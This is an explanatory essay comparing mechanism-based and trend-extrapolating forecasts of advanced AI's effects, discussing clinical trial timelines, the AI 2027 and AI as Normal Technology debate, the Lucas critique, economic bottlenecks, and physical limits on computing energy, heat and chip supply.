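# Reasoning from known mechanisms about the effects of advanced AI: physical limits, human psychology and markets

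## Two ways of arguing about what advanced AI will do

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will change medicine, work and economic growth tend to take one of two approaches. Some start from constraints that people already understand, such as the length of a drug trial, the power supply of a data centre or the years a firm needs to reorganise around an invention. Others extend the measured rise in AI capabilities some years ahead and ask what systems that capable would bring about. Full-length examples of both appeared in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) took the first approach in *AI as Normal Technology* and expected the large economic and social effects of AI to take decades. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) took the second in *AI 2027*, and described machines that overtake people at every task by the end of 2027, with effects over the next decade greater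 than those of the Industrial Revolution.

In this debate, a *mechanism* is a causal process whose parts researchers understand well enough to say what happens when one of them changes. A forecaster uses a mechanism as an *anchor* by starting a prediction from it and checking the prediction against it, which is different from the psychological bias called anchoring. *Capability extrapolation* means extending measured trends to predict what AI will be able to do, then predicting its effects from those capabilities.

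### A century of medicine in a decade

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that day that powerful AI, working with people, "could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade", according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*. He added that clinical trials would still need time. The idea goes back to his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in Asimov Press's *Levers for Biological Progress*, in which he predicted that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

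Someone who reasons from mechanisms breaks such a claim into the steps between a capable model and a cured patient, and asks how fast each step can go. Vas Narasimhan is well placed to do this because he runs the Swiss drugmaker Novartis. Fierce Biotech's *Novartis CEO Vas Narasimhan joins Anthropic's board* reported in April 2026 that he had also become a director of Amodei's company. In an interview summarised by the Israeli news site ynet (2026), he said a new drug takes 12 years to develop on average. About four of those years come before the first test in humans, and AI can already save up to two of them. He expects the whole process to take eight years within a decade, and hopes that the chance of success for a drug entering human trials will rise from 8 to 12 percent.

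At 12 years per drug, a century has room for about eight successive generations of drugs, each informed by how patients responded to the last. Fitting eight generations into ten years would leave about 15 months for each, and Narasimhan's eight-year process would allow only one in that time. This estimate is crude, because generations overlap and much medical progress does not depend on finishing a new drug. A decade could also produce a century's worth of new drugs if companies tested far more of them in parallel. But raising the success rate from 8 to 12 percent would multiply output by only 1.5, so a tenfold increase would still require nearly seven times as many drugs entering trials each year, and correspondingly more patients, clinics and money.

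Amodei has suggested that trials might shrink to a year if AI designs better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replied that he confuses a trial's chance of success with the time it takes to run. Her best evidence comes from osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Experiments on rats predict the human response so well that 83.7 percent of the final, large-scale trials succeed, against an average of about 57.8 percent across diseases. Those trials still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them to compare the groups.

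The example shows that confidence in a drug does not by itself speed up the proof. The delay comes partly from biology and partly from rules that people could change. Regulators could accept an earlier sign, such as bone density, in place of fractures, although Teslo reports that the effort to get that measure approved took 12 years. Narasimhan also allowed for a dramatic speed-up if regulators came to trust predictions of how a drug behaves in the body and asked for smaller trials.

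Forecasters who extrapolate capability respond by asking what a system far stronger than today's would do about the trials themselves. In a reply to the sceptics published by Asimov Press, one reader mentions better simulations and lab-grown organs, and argues that the slowness of today's trials is weak evidence about a world with such tools. The reader cites John von Neumann as a comparison, since he discovered no drugs but helped invent the digital computer, which many drug discoveries have since depended on.

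Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, and Narayanan and Kapoor read this as a limit on how fast anyone can safely learn from the real world. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It argues that the delay arose because the learner needed too much data, and that a better learner would remove it. The group also expects *superintelligence* (AI that far exceeds the best humans, or large organisations of humans, at nearly all cognitive work) to help remove obstacles such as red tape.

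The driving example is a fair objection to treating the pace of past machine learning as a law of nature, but it applies only partly to medicine. A faster learner gets more out of each hour on the road. In a clinical trial, though, no learner can detect in the first year a side effect that appears in the fifth, unless there is an earlier sign of it. Whether such signs exist depends on the human body and cannot be inferred from the trend in AI capability.

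Drug executives have attacked Amodei's prediction on both grounds. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, told the Wall Street Journal that about 50 AI companies had worked through his firm's data on 10,000 compounds without producing a working drug (Rawat, *Drugmaker CEOs Say AI Alone Can't Cure Diseases*). That result depends on the tools those companies had, and better tools could overturn it next year. Dave Ricks, who heads Eli Lilly, called randomised proof in humans "the long pole in the tent" (Kalinic, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*). His objection is more durable because that step remains slow however good the molecule is.

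### Jumps, steep curves and large effects

People on both sides often confuse three properties of a change: whether it comes as a jump, how fast it happens, and how large it ends up being.

If a quantity has doubled every year for a decade and next year's reading is a hundred times this year's, the change is discontinuous, meaning that it lies far above what the earlier trend implied. Now suppose the doubling time halves after each doubling, from twelve months to six, then three, and so on. In just under two years the quantity doubles seven times and grows 128-fold, where the old trend would have given a fourfold rise. The curve has no gaps, and someone measuring it every week can see it steepen, but someone measuring it once a year records an ordinary doubling and then a 64-fold jump.

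*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, forecasts that AI progress will steepen. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that automation would take over AI development gradually, with no single moment at which *recursive self-improvement* (AI speeding up the research that produces its successors) arrives. The AI Futures Project agreed, writing that "there are no discontinuities in our model", and compared its curves to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. So the claim that progress will be gradual does not by itself count against the scenario. The two groups disagree about how steep the curve will get and how a steep curve inside an AI company would affect the world outside it.

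How quickly an effect arrives is also separate from how large it ends up being. *AI 2027* includes an illustration in which AI makes research on training methods a hundred times faster. If the cost of training a model of a given quality used to halve every year, it now halves every 3.65 days. Diminishing returns soon set in, and the cost levels off after five to ten halvings, which take 18 to 37 days. Training is then between 32 and about 1,000 times cheaper, a reduction that human researchers would have achieved in five to ten years. *AI 2027* uses the example to argue that faster research reaches the same limits sooner. Electricity, by contrast, had a very large effect on factories, but that effect took some 40 years to arrive.

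In a passage of his 2024 essay that Lockwood, a computing engineer, quotes with approval, Amodei was open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, yet "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year". The average rate he was open to is at least as fast as the one he doubted, since 1,000 years of progress in ten years is 100 years of progress per year. The two statements are consistent if he has a delay in mind. Some steps take years however much intelligence goes into them, and many advances can arrive together once those steps are complete. Amodei is hard to place in either camp because he expects enormous effects and uses known slow steps to work out how soon they could come.

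### From Good to the essays of 2025

According to EA Crux Project's *Rapid AI Takeover*, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, meaning a runaway increase in machine intelligence. The reasoning, as the economist Noah Smith puts it in his newsletter Noahpinion, is that the smarter AI gets, the faster it can make itself smarter. The novelist Vernor Vinge wrote stories based on the idea and predicted that the explosion would come between 2005 and 2030.

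In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated what advanced AI would do in a series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected gradual change like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which many people improve many technologies and build on each other's inventions, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. Yudkowsky expected the change to be extremely fast.

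Their exchange only partly matches the present one. Yudkowsky reasoned from self-improvement, a proposed mechanism that nobody had yet seen at work, rather than from a measured trend. By 2025 the forecasters who expected fast change had measured trends to extend. *AI 2027* bases its account of 2025 and 2026 largely on straight-line extrapolations of computing power, algorithmic efficiency and test scores. From 2027 on, it assumes faster growth, to allow for AI's contribution to its own development. It describes this later part as much less predictable, and says that AI's progress from competent research engineer to superhuman at everything could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than described. Its forecasters added a note in November 2025 to say that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI of this kind, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

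Narayanan and Kapoor built on studies of how earlier inventions spread. In September 2025, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they summarized their thesis as the claim that a long causal chain lies between a gain in AI capability and its effect on society. They argued that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the system, so improving its design cannot remove them. Although they called AI "normal", they compared it to electricity and expected profound effects.

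### Positions in late 2026

AI has become so capable that the dispute can no longer be about capability alone. In 2023 leading models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In autumn 2026 AI took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, as the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel notes in an argument that Noahpinion quotes. But Rawat reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has not yet cleared any drug designed by AI.

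Each camp has a reason to discount the other's half of that record. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in AI as Normal Technology that their framework predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt it. The AI Futures Project holds that the boldest users set the pace, and that the most important of these are AI companies themselves, governments and armed forces. It therefore learns little from a hospital's caution about adopting AI. It sees self-improvement as the central disagreement and expects it to make calculations about what AI cannot do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that self-improvement was never their crux, because the external limits would remain.

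Narayanan has since attached a condition to the thesis. In 2025 he and Kapoor applied it even to a world with self-improving AI. In a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. But he also said that he was not losing much sleep over the prospect, and that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He described the discontinuity by its effects, as one that makes future impacts look very different from past ones. AI research that sped up smoothly, as in *AI 2027*, could therefore meet his description without any jump in capability.

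Whether such a speed-up has begun is now the most active part of the argument. Noah Smith surveyed the debate on his blog Noahpinion in November 2026. On one side, the technology writer Ramez Naam and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas stress that each further gain in AI takes more resources than the last. On the other, Patel thinks AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI already excels. Smith doubts that the answer matters as much as both sides suppose, because he argues that even at the present steady rate, AI will be superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. He also questions whether smooth progress in AI must produce smooth economic growth. Technologies usually reach a threshold at which they become worth adopting, and productivity in the industry concerned then rises very quickly for a short time. If that holds for AI, steady improvement in its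 capabilities could still produce sudden effects, one industry at a time.

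## When a known mechanism supports a prediction

Smith's thresholds are a simple case in which knowing the cause gives a better prediction than extending the past record. Suppose firms pay people $30 for a task that an AI system can do equally well for $240, and the AI's price halves every year. Firms have no reason to switch during the first three years, so a forecaster who extends that record would predict no switching in the fourth. A forecaster who knows that firms buy the cheaper of two equal services would compare the prices and expect firms to switch soon after the third year ends.

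A trend is evidence that something has happened regularly under the conditions so far, but it gives little indication of how long those conditions will last. Someone who understands the mechanism behind the trend knows which conditions it needs, and can often work out when the trend should stop and which direction it will then change. A prediction made this way is only as good as the knowledge of the mechanism, and philosophers and economists have found several ways such knowledge can fail in a new situation.

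### What a mechanism is

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives one of the most cited definitions of a mechanism: "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting state to a final one. The entities are the parts, and the activities are what the parts do. A nerve cell, for example, passes on a signal by releasing molecules that drift across a small gap, bind to receptors on the next cell and change its voltage. Someone who knows these steps can predict that a drug occupying the receptors will block the signal, even if nobody has tried it, because the molecules will still cross the gap but have nowhere to bind. A record of past successful signals would not support that prediction, because it doesn't show how the signal gets across.

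If A leads to B and B leads to C, a full description of the mechanism names the activity that links each step to the next. Machamer and colleagues call a description a *sketch* if it has gaps where nobody can explain a link. A full description also covers the set-up conditions, such as temperature and acidity, which textbooks often leave out for simplicity. A forecaster needs to include them, because a mechanism may stop working when an unmentioned condition changes.

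A complete and plausible description of a mechanism can still be false. In 1954 the biologist James Watson proposed that amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, line up by fitting into holes of different shapes along a molecule of RNA. The proposal relied on known molecules and would have explained how cells put amino acids in order. But biologists then found that the RNA in ribosomes, where cells make proteins, hardly differs between species, so its holes could not account for the large differences in their proteins. The real process also needs two other kinds of RNA.

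Machamer and colleagues drew their examples from molecular biology and the study of nerve cells, and left open whether their account fits social mechanisms. Philosophers in this tradition have mostly avoided strict criteria for what counts as a mechanism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, so calling something a mechanism doesn't by itself make a prediction more credible. "Institutions resist change" is only a sketch of a mechanism until someone specifies who resists, what they do and how long they delay the change. "Smarter AI builds smarter AI" is also a sketch, because it leaves out the same kind of detail.

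### Carrying a mechanism to a new setting

Nobody has observed a world with AI far more advanced than today's, so every mechanism in this debate was learned from other settings. The philosopher Daniel Steel's 2008 book *Across the Boundaries* examines that kind of transfer. According to Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, Steel thought that earlier accounts had left two difficulties unsolved. The first, which he called the *extrapolator's circle*, is that to know that rats are a good guide to humans, a researcher seems to need the very knowledge of humans that the rats were meant to supply. The second, the *problem of difference*, is that rats and humans differ in ways that matter, so a useful method has to work despite those differences.

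Steel's solution was to learn the mechanism thoroughly in rats and then compare it with the human one only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. A few well-chosen checks can then replace full knowledge of the human mechanism. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by moulds that causes cancer in rats. Rats are the best animal model for its effects on people, but the two species process it differently, so researchers have to check the processing steps in particular.

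This method can show the direction of an effect but not its size, whereas most disputes about AI concern size and speed. If aflatoxin promotes cancer in rats, with no side branch of the mechanism working the other way, and if the mechanism is intact in at least some people, then aflatoxin promotes cancer in people too, but the method doesn't show how strongly. Russo adds that different mechanisms can produce the same statistical pattern, so finding the same effect in rats and people does not prove that the same process caused it.

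Cartwright, another philosopher of science, describes how people skipped the comparison and wrongly expected a nutrition project to work in Bangladesh. The project had succeeded in India, but after six years in Bangladesh, malnutrition was as common in the areas with the project as in those without it. The lessons had some effect, since caregivers in the project areas knew more about looking after children, but this knowledge did not lead to better-fed children. Cartwright blames the failed forecast on simple induction, the assumption that what worked in one place will work in the next.

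Applying Steel's method to AI means asking which steps in a familiar process AI would change. An osteoporosis trial has to wait for fractures to occur, and that wait is the same whether a person or an AI designed the drug. AI is more likely to change the number of patients a regulator wants to see. Capability extrapolation faces the same problem, because forecasters use a test score from one setting to predict performance in another. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott suggests that many difficulties in research on large language models are questions about the limits of extrapolation.

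### The Lucas critique

Economists in the 1970s had statistical models that forecast the economy well over short periods, and they used the same models to predict the effects of new policies. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that accurate short-term forecasts were no evidence that the models could reliably predict those effects. The models contained measured relations, such as how much investment rises when machines become cheaper. These relations came from people's decisions, which depended on their expectations. A new policy would change those expectations, and so could change the relations.

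One of his examples concerns a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. This version keeps his interest rate of 14 percent and wear of 15 percent a year but leaves out taxes on profit. Using a 100-dollar machine for a year costs the firm 29 dollars, which is the price plus 14 dollars of interest, minus the 85 dollars that the worn machine is still worth.

Now the government permanently pays a tenth of the price of every new machine. The firm pays 90 dollars, or 102.60 with interest. Later buyers will also get the credit, so the worn machine is worth only 76.50. A year's use therefore costs 26.10 dollars, which is 2.90 less than before. An economist measures how much investment rises in response.

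Next the government offers the same credit for one year only. An economist who relies on the measured relation predicts the same rise in investment as before. But new machines will cost 100 dollars again next year, so the worn machine will keep its value of 85 dollars, and a year's use costs 17.60 dollars. The saving is 11.40 dollars, almost four times as large as under the lasting credit. In Lucas's model investment responds in proportion to the saving, so it rises almost four times as much as the economist predicted. The original measurement was accurate, but the relation held only while firms expected credits to last.

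Lucas also allowed for firms that put off buying while they wait for the credit to return. For a credit that lasts a year and comes back after five years on average, he found an effect about 4.5 times what the standard method implied. For one that comes and goes constantly, the factor was about seven. He thought more realistic delays in investment would probably lower the 4.5 figure somewhat.

A relation can also disappear entirely. In another of his examples, producers see the price of their own goods rise, cannot tell at first whether all prices are rising, and produce more. This creates a stable link between inflation and output in the data. If a government permanently raises inflation to exploit that link, producers come to expect it and the extra output disappears.

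Lucas was concerned with people who revise their plans when a policy changes. Steel's broader term, *structure-altering*, covers any intervention that changes a mechanism and not only its inputs, and advanced AI could well be one. The same objection applies to extrapolating trends in AI capability. According to *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), the performance of AI systems depends chiefly on data and computing power, and better algorithms have doubled the efficiency with which developers use computing power every 9 to 16 months. Companies paid for that computing power out of growing budgets, and people did most of the research. The trend should slow if budgets stop growing and may steepen if AI takes over the research, but a straight line through past test scores would miss both changes.

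The same objection applies to assuming that AI will spread at the speed of an older technology. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that households took up the internet gradually in the 1990s because they had to wait for cheaper computers, faster connections and more websites, and learned to use it in the meantime. A new AI feature can reach hundreds of millions of people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think this removed only one of several steps and probably made adoption slightly faster, since habits and organisations still take time to change. Comparing the steps is sounder than copying the internet's timetable. But the pace of the remaining steps was also observed when people did all the reorganising, and it might not hold if AI did part of it.

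Predictions of very fast growth also rest on old measurements. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the US economy implying that one percent more research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32 percent. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, dismisses much of the fitting of growth models to past data as curve fitting. It predicts that the return to research effort will fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they push their models beyond the range in which anyone has seen them work, and give this as a reason to avoid high confidence.

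A model built on causes can still have this problem. Lucas's followers replaced the old statistical models with ones derived from individual decisions. *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015), an essay on an economics blog, objects that these models had to be drastically simplified before they gave any numbers. It argues that unstable numbers are a reason to doubt the forecasts of any such model. Even the machine example assumes that the price stays at 100 dollars, which would be unlikely if every firm rushed to buy one in the same year.

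### Ceilings, rate limits and bottlenecks

Arguments that something will hold back AI's effects take three forms. A *ceiling* is a level that a quantity cannot exceed. If a hospital already cures 95 percent of patients with some disease, AI can add at most five percentage points. A *rate limit* restricts how fast something can happen but not how far it can go. An osteoporosis trial, for example, takes three to five years. A *bottleneck* is a scarce input or slow step that limits the whole process when everything else improves. If a report takes eight days to write and two to check, an AI that writes it instantly makes the work only five times faster, because checking still takes two days.

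The prediction an argument supports depends on which of these it has established. The length of clinical trials is a rate limit, so it only delays AI's effect on medicine, though people sometimes treat it as a reason to doubt that AI will ever transform the field. A bottleneck can disappear as soon as someone finds a way to widen it.

Four questions help to judge such a limit. Does it constrain outcomes at the level claimed? Has anyone quantified it? Can something else replace whatever is scarce? Does it stay fixed when AI changes the setting?

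All growth must meet a limit eventually, so the existence of a limit proves little. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, which summarizes a paper by Erdil and Besiroglu that the research group also published, examines whether resource limits would bind quickly and severely enough to prevent very fast growth. The hospital's ceiling rules out a tenfold rise in cures, but AI could still halve the number of failures. A five-year trial rules out proof by next year but not within a decade. In the report example, a second checker saves at most one day in ten while the writing still takes eight, but nearly doubles the speed once AI does the writing in an hour.

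An argument about a ceiling needs to give its level, one about a rate limit needs to give a time, and one about a bottleneck needs to give two figures: how much of the work it affects and how poorly other things can substitute for it. In Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis of whether people's preference for human-made goods and services would hold back growth, output could still rise about eightfold if people insist on human work for a quarter of what they consume and accept substitutes very reluctantly. It could rise about 3,200-fold if they insist on human work for a tenth and are more flexible. The claim that people will always want human nurses and teachers is therefore not enough to predict how much this preference would limit growth.

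Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input holds back output. It is a third in the eightfold case and about 0.7 in the 3,200-fold case. The same question applies outside economics, though the replacement may look quite different. A hospital near its ceiling for cures can prevent the disease instead. An osteoporosis trial can track bone density, if regulators allow it. A firm short of human checkers can try an automated one, though it may miss errors that a person would have caught.

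The work of Lucas and Steel bears on the last question. No AI can raise a cure rate above 100 percent, but regulators could change the length of a trial, and a firm with too many AI-written reports to check would have a strong reason to train more checkers. AI can also tighten a limit, for example if the reports lengthen the queue faster than the firm can train people. AI as Normal Technology describes something similar in legal services and scientific research, where strong competition turns productivity gains into an arms race with little benefit to society.

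### Missing numbers and missing steps

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could cause *explosive growth*, which they define as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the usual rate of advanced economies. They say that many of the arguments "lack quantitative specificity". For instance, some critics assert that physical limits or scarce inputs would soon stop an acceleration, but don't work out how much acceleration those limits would allow.

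The complaint is fair when a critic claims to have ruled out a particular growth rate. But it does not show that the bottleneck is absent, and a stated number may be little more than a guess. One of Erdil and Besiroglu's own calculations depends on how much computing an AI worker would need, which they infer from estimates for the human brain. With their central estimate, a fairly ordinary saving rate is enough for explosive growth, but with an estimate ten times higher, they find it unlikely at the hardware prices of the time. The calculation is still useful because it shows which quantity to investigate.

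Forecasters who extrapolate capability face a matching complaint, that they jump from what a system can do to how it will change the world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor divide that path into four stages, each with its own speed limits: developers build a model, they turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to accommodate them. As evidence they point to Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, who predicted in 2021 what the world would look like in 2026. They call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that his predictions about its social effects were wrong overall even in direction, and he conceded this.

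One forecaster's record isn't conclusive, but it shows that someone can be right about capability and wrong about its effects. Even if a forecast skipped a step, that step may be quick, so someone still has to measure how long it takes. Some paths from capability to effect are also shorter than others. For example, an AI company can use its own model for research without outside customers or a new law.

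Known mechanisms can also support a faster forecast. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, contrasts extrapolating from past capabilities with reasoning from first principles, such as the resources the brain uses, the data available for a task and the cost of telling a system whether it has succeeded. A forecaster could use such facts to argue that AI will soon gain a skill it lacks today, even if past scores have barely improved.

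### Mechanisms and reference classes

A forecaster can also predict an event without knowing its causes, by collecting similar past cases (a *reference class*) and counting how often the event happened in them. The weakness of this method is that someone has to decide which cases count as similar. An argument from a mechanism can work without similar cases, but its steps have to be correct.

Erdil and Besiroglu use both methods to estimate the chance that a new bottleneck would appear before economic growth became ten times faster. They first count the new bottlenecks since the agricultural era and find one, slow population growth. Growth has sped up by a factor of about 30 in that time, or one and a half tenfold steps, so a standard rule for estimating chances from few observations gives about a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck within the next tenfold step. After examining land, energy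 and capital one by one, they settle on a substantially lower figure.

The 40 percent figure is very rough because the count is based on one bottleneck in one history. But it allows for obstacles nobody has thought of, which inspecting land, energy and capital cannot do.

Erdil and Besiroglu also respond to the most familiar reference class, earlier inventions. Computers, electricity, cars and aeroplanes all changed daily life, yet income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2 percent a year. They accept this as a good reason to expect no explosion in growth from a typical new technology, even cheap fusion power. They make an exception for AI that can do most human work. An economy can use its output to build more machines but can't use it in the same way to produce more workers, and such AI would remove that restriction. Whether this is enough to cause explosive growth is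 a separate question, but it is the right kind of reply because it identifies a specific difference in mechanism between AI and earlier inventions.

The comparison between AI and electricity mixes the two kinds of argument. The reference-class argument is that electricity took some 40 years to transform factories, so AI, as a technology of the same general kind, will also take decades. The mechanism argument is that factories gained little from electricity until their owners rebuilt them around electric motors, and that firms will have to rebuild themselves around AI in a similar way. Someone could challenge the first argument by showing that other general-purpose technologies spread much faster, but only evidence about how firms take up AI would count against the second.

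Narayanan and Kapoor rely on both a mechanism and a historical comparison. In *AI as Normal Technology* they describe the core of their thesis as a causal framework, and also as a "historically grounded default" for thinking about technology. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* also uses both. It argues that AI's hardest problems constrain its potential, which is a claim about a bottleneck, and it expects AI to be transformative in the way the internet was, which is a comparison. The comparison can hold even if the mechanism does not. If firms could put AI to full use without reorganising anything, the mechanism borrowed from electricity would not apply, even if AI took 40 years to spread for some other reason.

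## Physical limits: energy, heat, chips and factories

Physical laws are the firmest of the known mechanisms, because no invention or policy can change them. But the limits they directly impose are far beyond what computers and factories do today. In practice, companies run into much closer physical limits, such as a shortage of power equipment, which mostly affect how fast they can build.

### The least energy a computation can use

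In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. A computer erases a bit (a single 0 or 1) when it resets a piece of memory without keeping a record of what was there. Two possible states become one, and thermodynamics requires the lost disorder to reappear in the surroundings as heat. The minimum heat per bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this *Landauer limit* is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. At this limit, one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, could erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

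*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023, a translation of a 2018 paper) puts the energy of one switching step in a modern computer at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, some 3,500 times the limit.

The limit also applies only to erasure. In principle, a machine can copy data into blank memory while releasing almost no heat, because the process can be reversed to recover the earlier state. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, use this case to show that the accounting has to include the blank memory. The machine eventually runs out of it, and clearing it for reuse takes at least the minimum energy. The limit therefore holds for a machine that works in repeated cycles with a fixed amount of memory. Even then, it does not restrict how much the machine achieves with each bit. For example, an algorithm that finds the same answer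 in a tenth of the steps can find ten times as many answers with the same energy.

How far the present kind of chip can improve matters more for forecasting. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated this for CMOS, the technology used in nearly all processors. They added up the energy used in two ways, the first of which is switching transistors. A switch that worked at the Landauer limit would be unreliable, so they allowed between 10 and 350 times that energy. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes a circuit of about 300 transistors, and about a tenth of them switch at any one time, which gives a minimum of 30 switches per operation. They allowed up to 3,000 because a real chip also needs circuits to control the calculation.

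The second use of energy is charging the wires between transistors. This energy rises with the length of the wire and with the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage cuts it to a quarter. Chips run at about 0.7 volts, and Ho and colleagues assumed this could fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. They then drew random values from all these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency each time.

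The typical result was about 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023. That is 7.7 doublings, but the estimate is rough, and one standard deviation either way spans about 40 to 1,000 times. The efficiency of such chips had been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that pace, the 7.7 doublings would take about 21 years from 2023, and a little over one would have happened by late 2026.

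An energy limit also sets a minimum price for computing. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost $30,000 and that the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If the hardware became free, efficiency rose 207-fold and the price of electricity stayed the same, a given computation would be about 2,300 times cheaper, which is the most its price could fall on chips of this kind.

The estimate excludes several other kinds of chip, including ones that recover the energy of each switch instead of losing it as heat. It is uncertain whether engineers can make those practical, but they have got past an apparent limit by redesigning chips before. In the early 2000s an industry road map projected that current leaking through transistors would account for most of a processor's power use by the end of the decade. That did not happen. Leakage was a real mechanism, but its size depended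 on the transistor's design, and in the 2010s manufacturers adopted the FinFET, which leaks orders of magnitude less.

### Heat and the growth rate

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, which is an average of 55 gigawatts. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, roughly two million times as much. Data centres' electricity use would have to double 21 times to match that. How long this would take depends on the growth rate. It would take about a century if use doubled every five years, and about two decades if it doubled every year.

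Waste heat would disrupt the climate well before that point. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so 1 percent more heat raises the temperature by about a quarter of a percent, or 0.7°C. Data centres would add that much after a little over 14 doublings, which would take 72 years at the slower rate and 14 years at the faster one. This assumes they run on fossil or nuclear energy, because solar panels and wind turbines mostly redirect energy that the Earth would have absorbed anyway.

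Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, make that distinction too, but they predict that heat will become the main bottleneck for AI "in the coming decades" if computing keeps growing exponentially. They do not give a value for the planet's limit or calculate when AI would reach it. For data centres to add 1 percent to the Earth's heat within 30 years, their electricity use would have to double about every two years. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the next doubling to take until 2030.

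*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates how long growth can continue before it reaches physical limits. With steady growth, the time left is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to present use, divided by the growth rate. Even a very large limit can therefore be reached soon. At 15 percent a year, a limit ten times higher takes only 15 more years to reach. They find that at this rate, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years.

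Nachtrieb and Smith get that date by applying 15 percent, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, to all human energy use, which is questionable. If only data centres' energy use grows at that rate, starting from 55 gigawatts, the same formula gives about 106 years. Nachtrieb and Smith also expect that expensive electricity and more efficient machines may slow the growth long before then.

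The same reasoning applies to economic growth as a whole. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world could increase its energy use about a thousandfold before it matched incoming sunlight. Land is a tighter limit, since cities and other built-up areas could expand only about 67-fold before they covered all habitable land. Even if each unit of output kept needing as much land as it does now, the economy could grow for 16 years at 30 percent a year, the threshold for explosive growth, before reaching that limit. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think such limits are unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Their calculation answers one objection to explosive growth but is not evidence that growth will accelerate.

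### Power, chips and the time it takes to build

In the next few years the limits come from equipment. The IEA projected in November 2026 that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). According to the agency, slow grid connections hold back growth, as do shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit. Developers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland have planned far more data centres than the local grids can now support, and will not build all of them.

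The supply of chips has grown much faster than the supply of power. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Five more years at 2.5-fold would bring a nearly hundredfold increase. If energy efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, it will improve only 3.6-fold, so the chips sold at the end of those five years would need about 27 times as much power as those sold at the start. Anyone who extends the chip trend to 2030 has to explain where that power would come from or why efficiency would improve faster.

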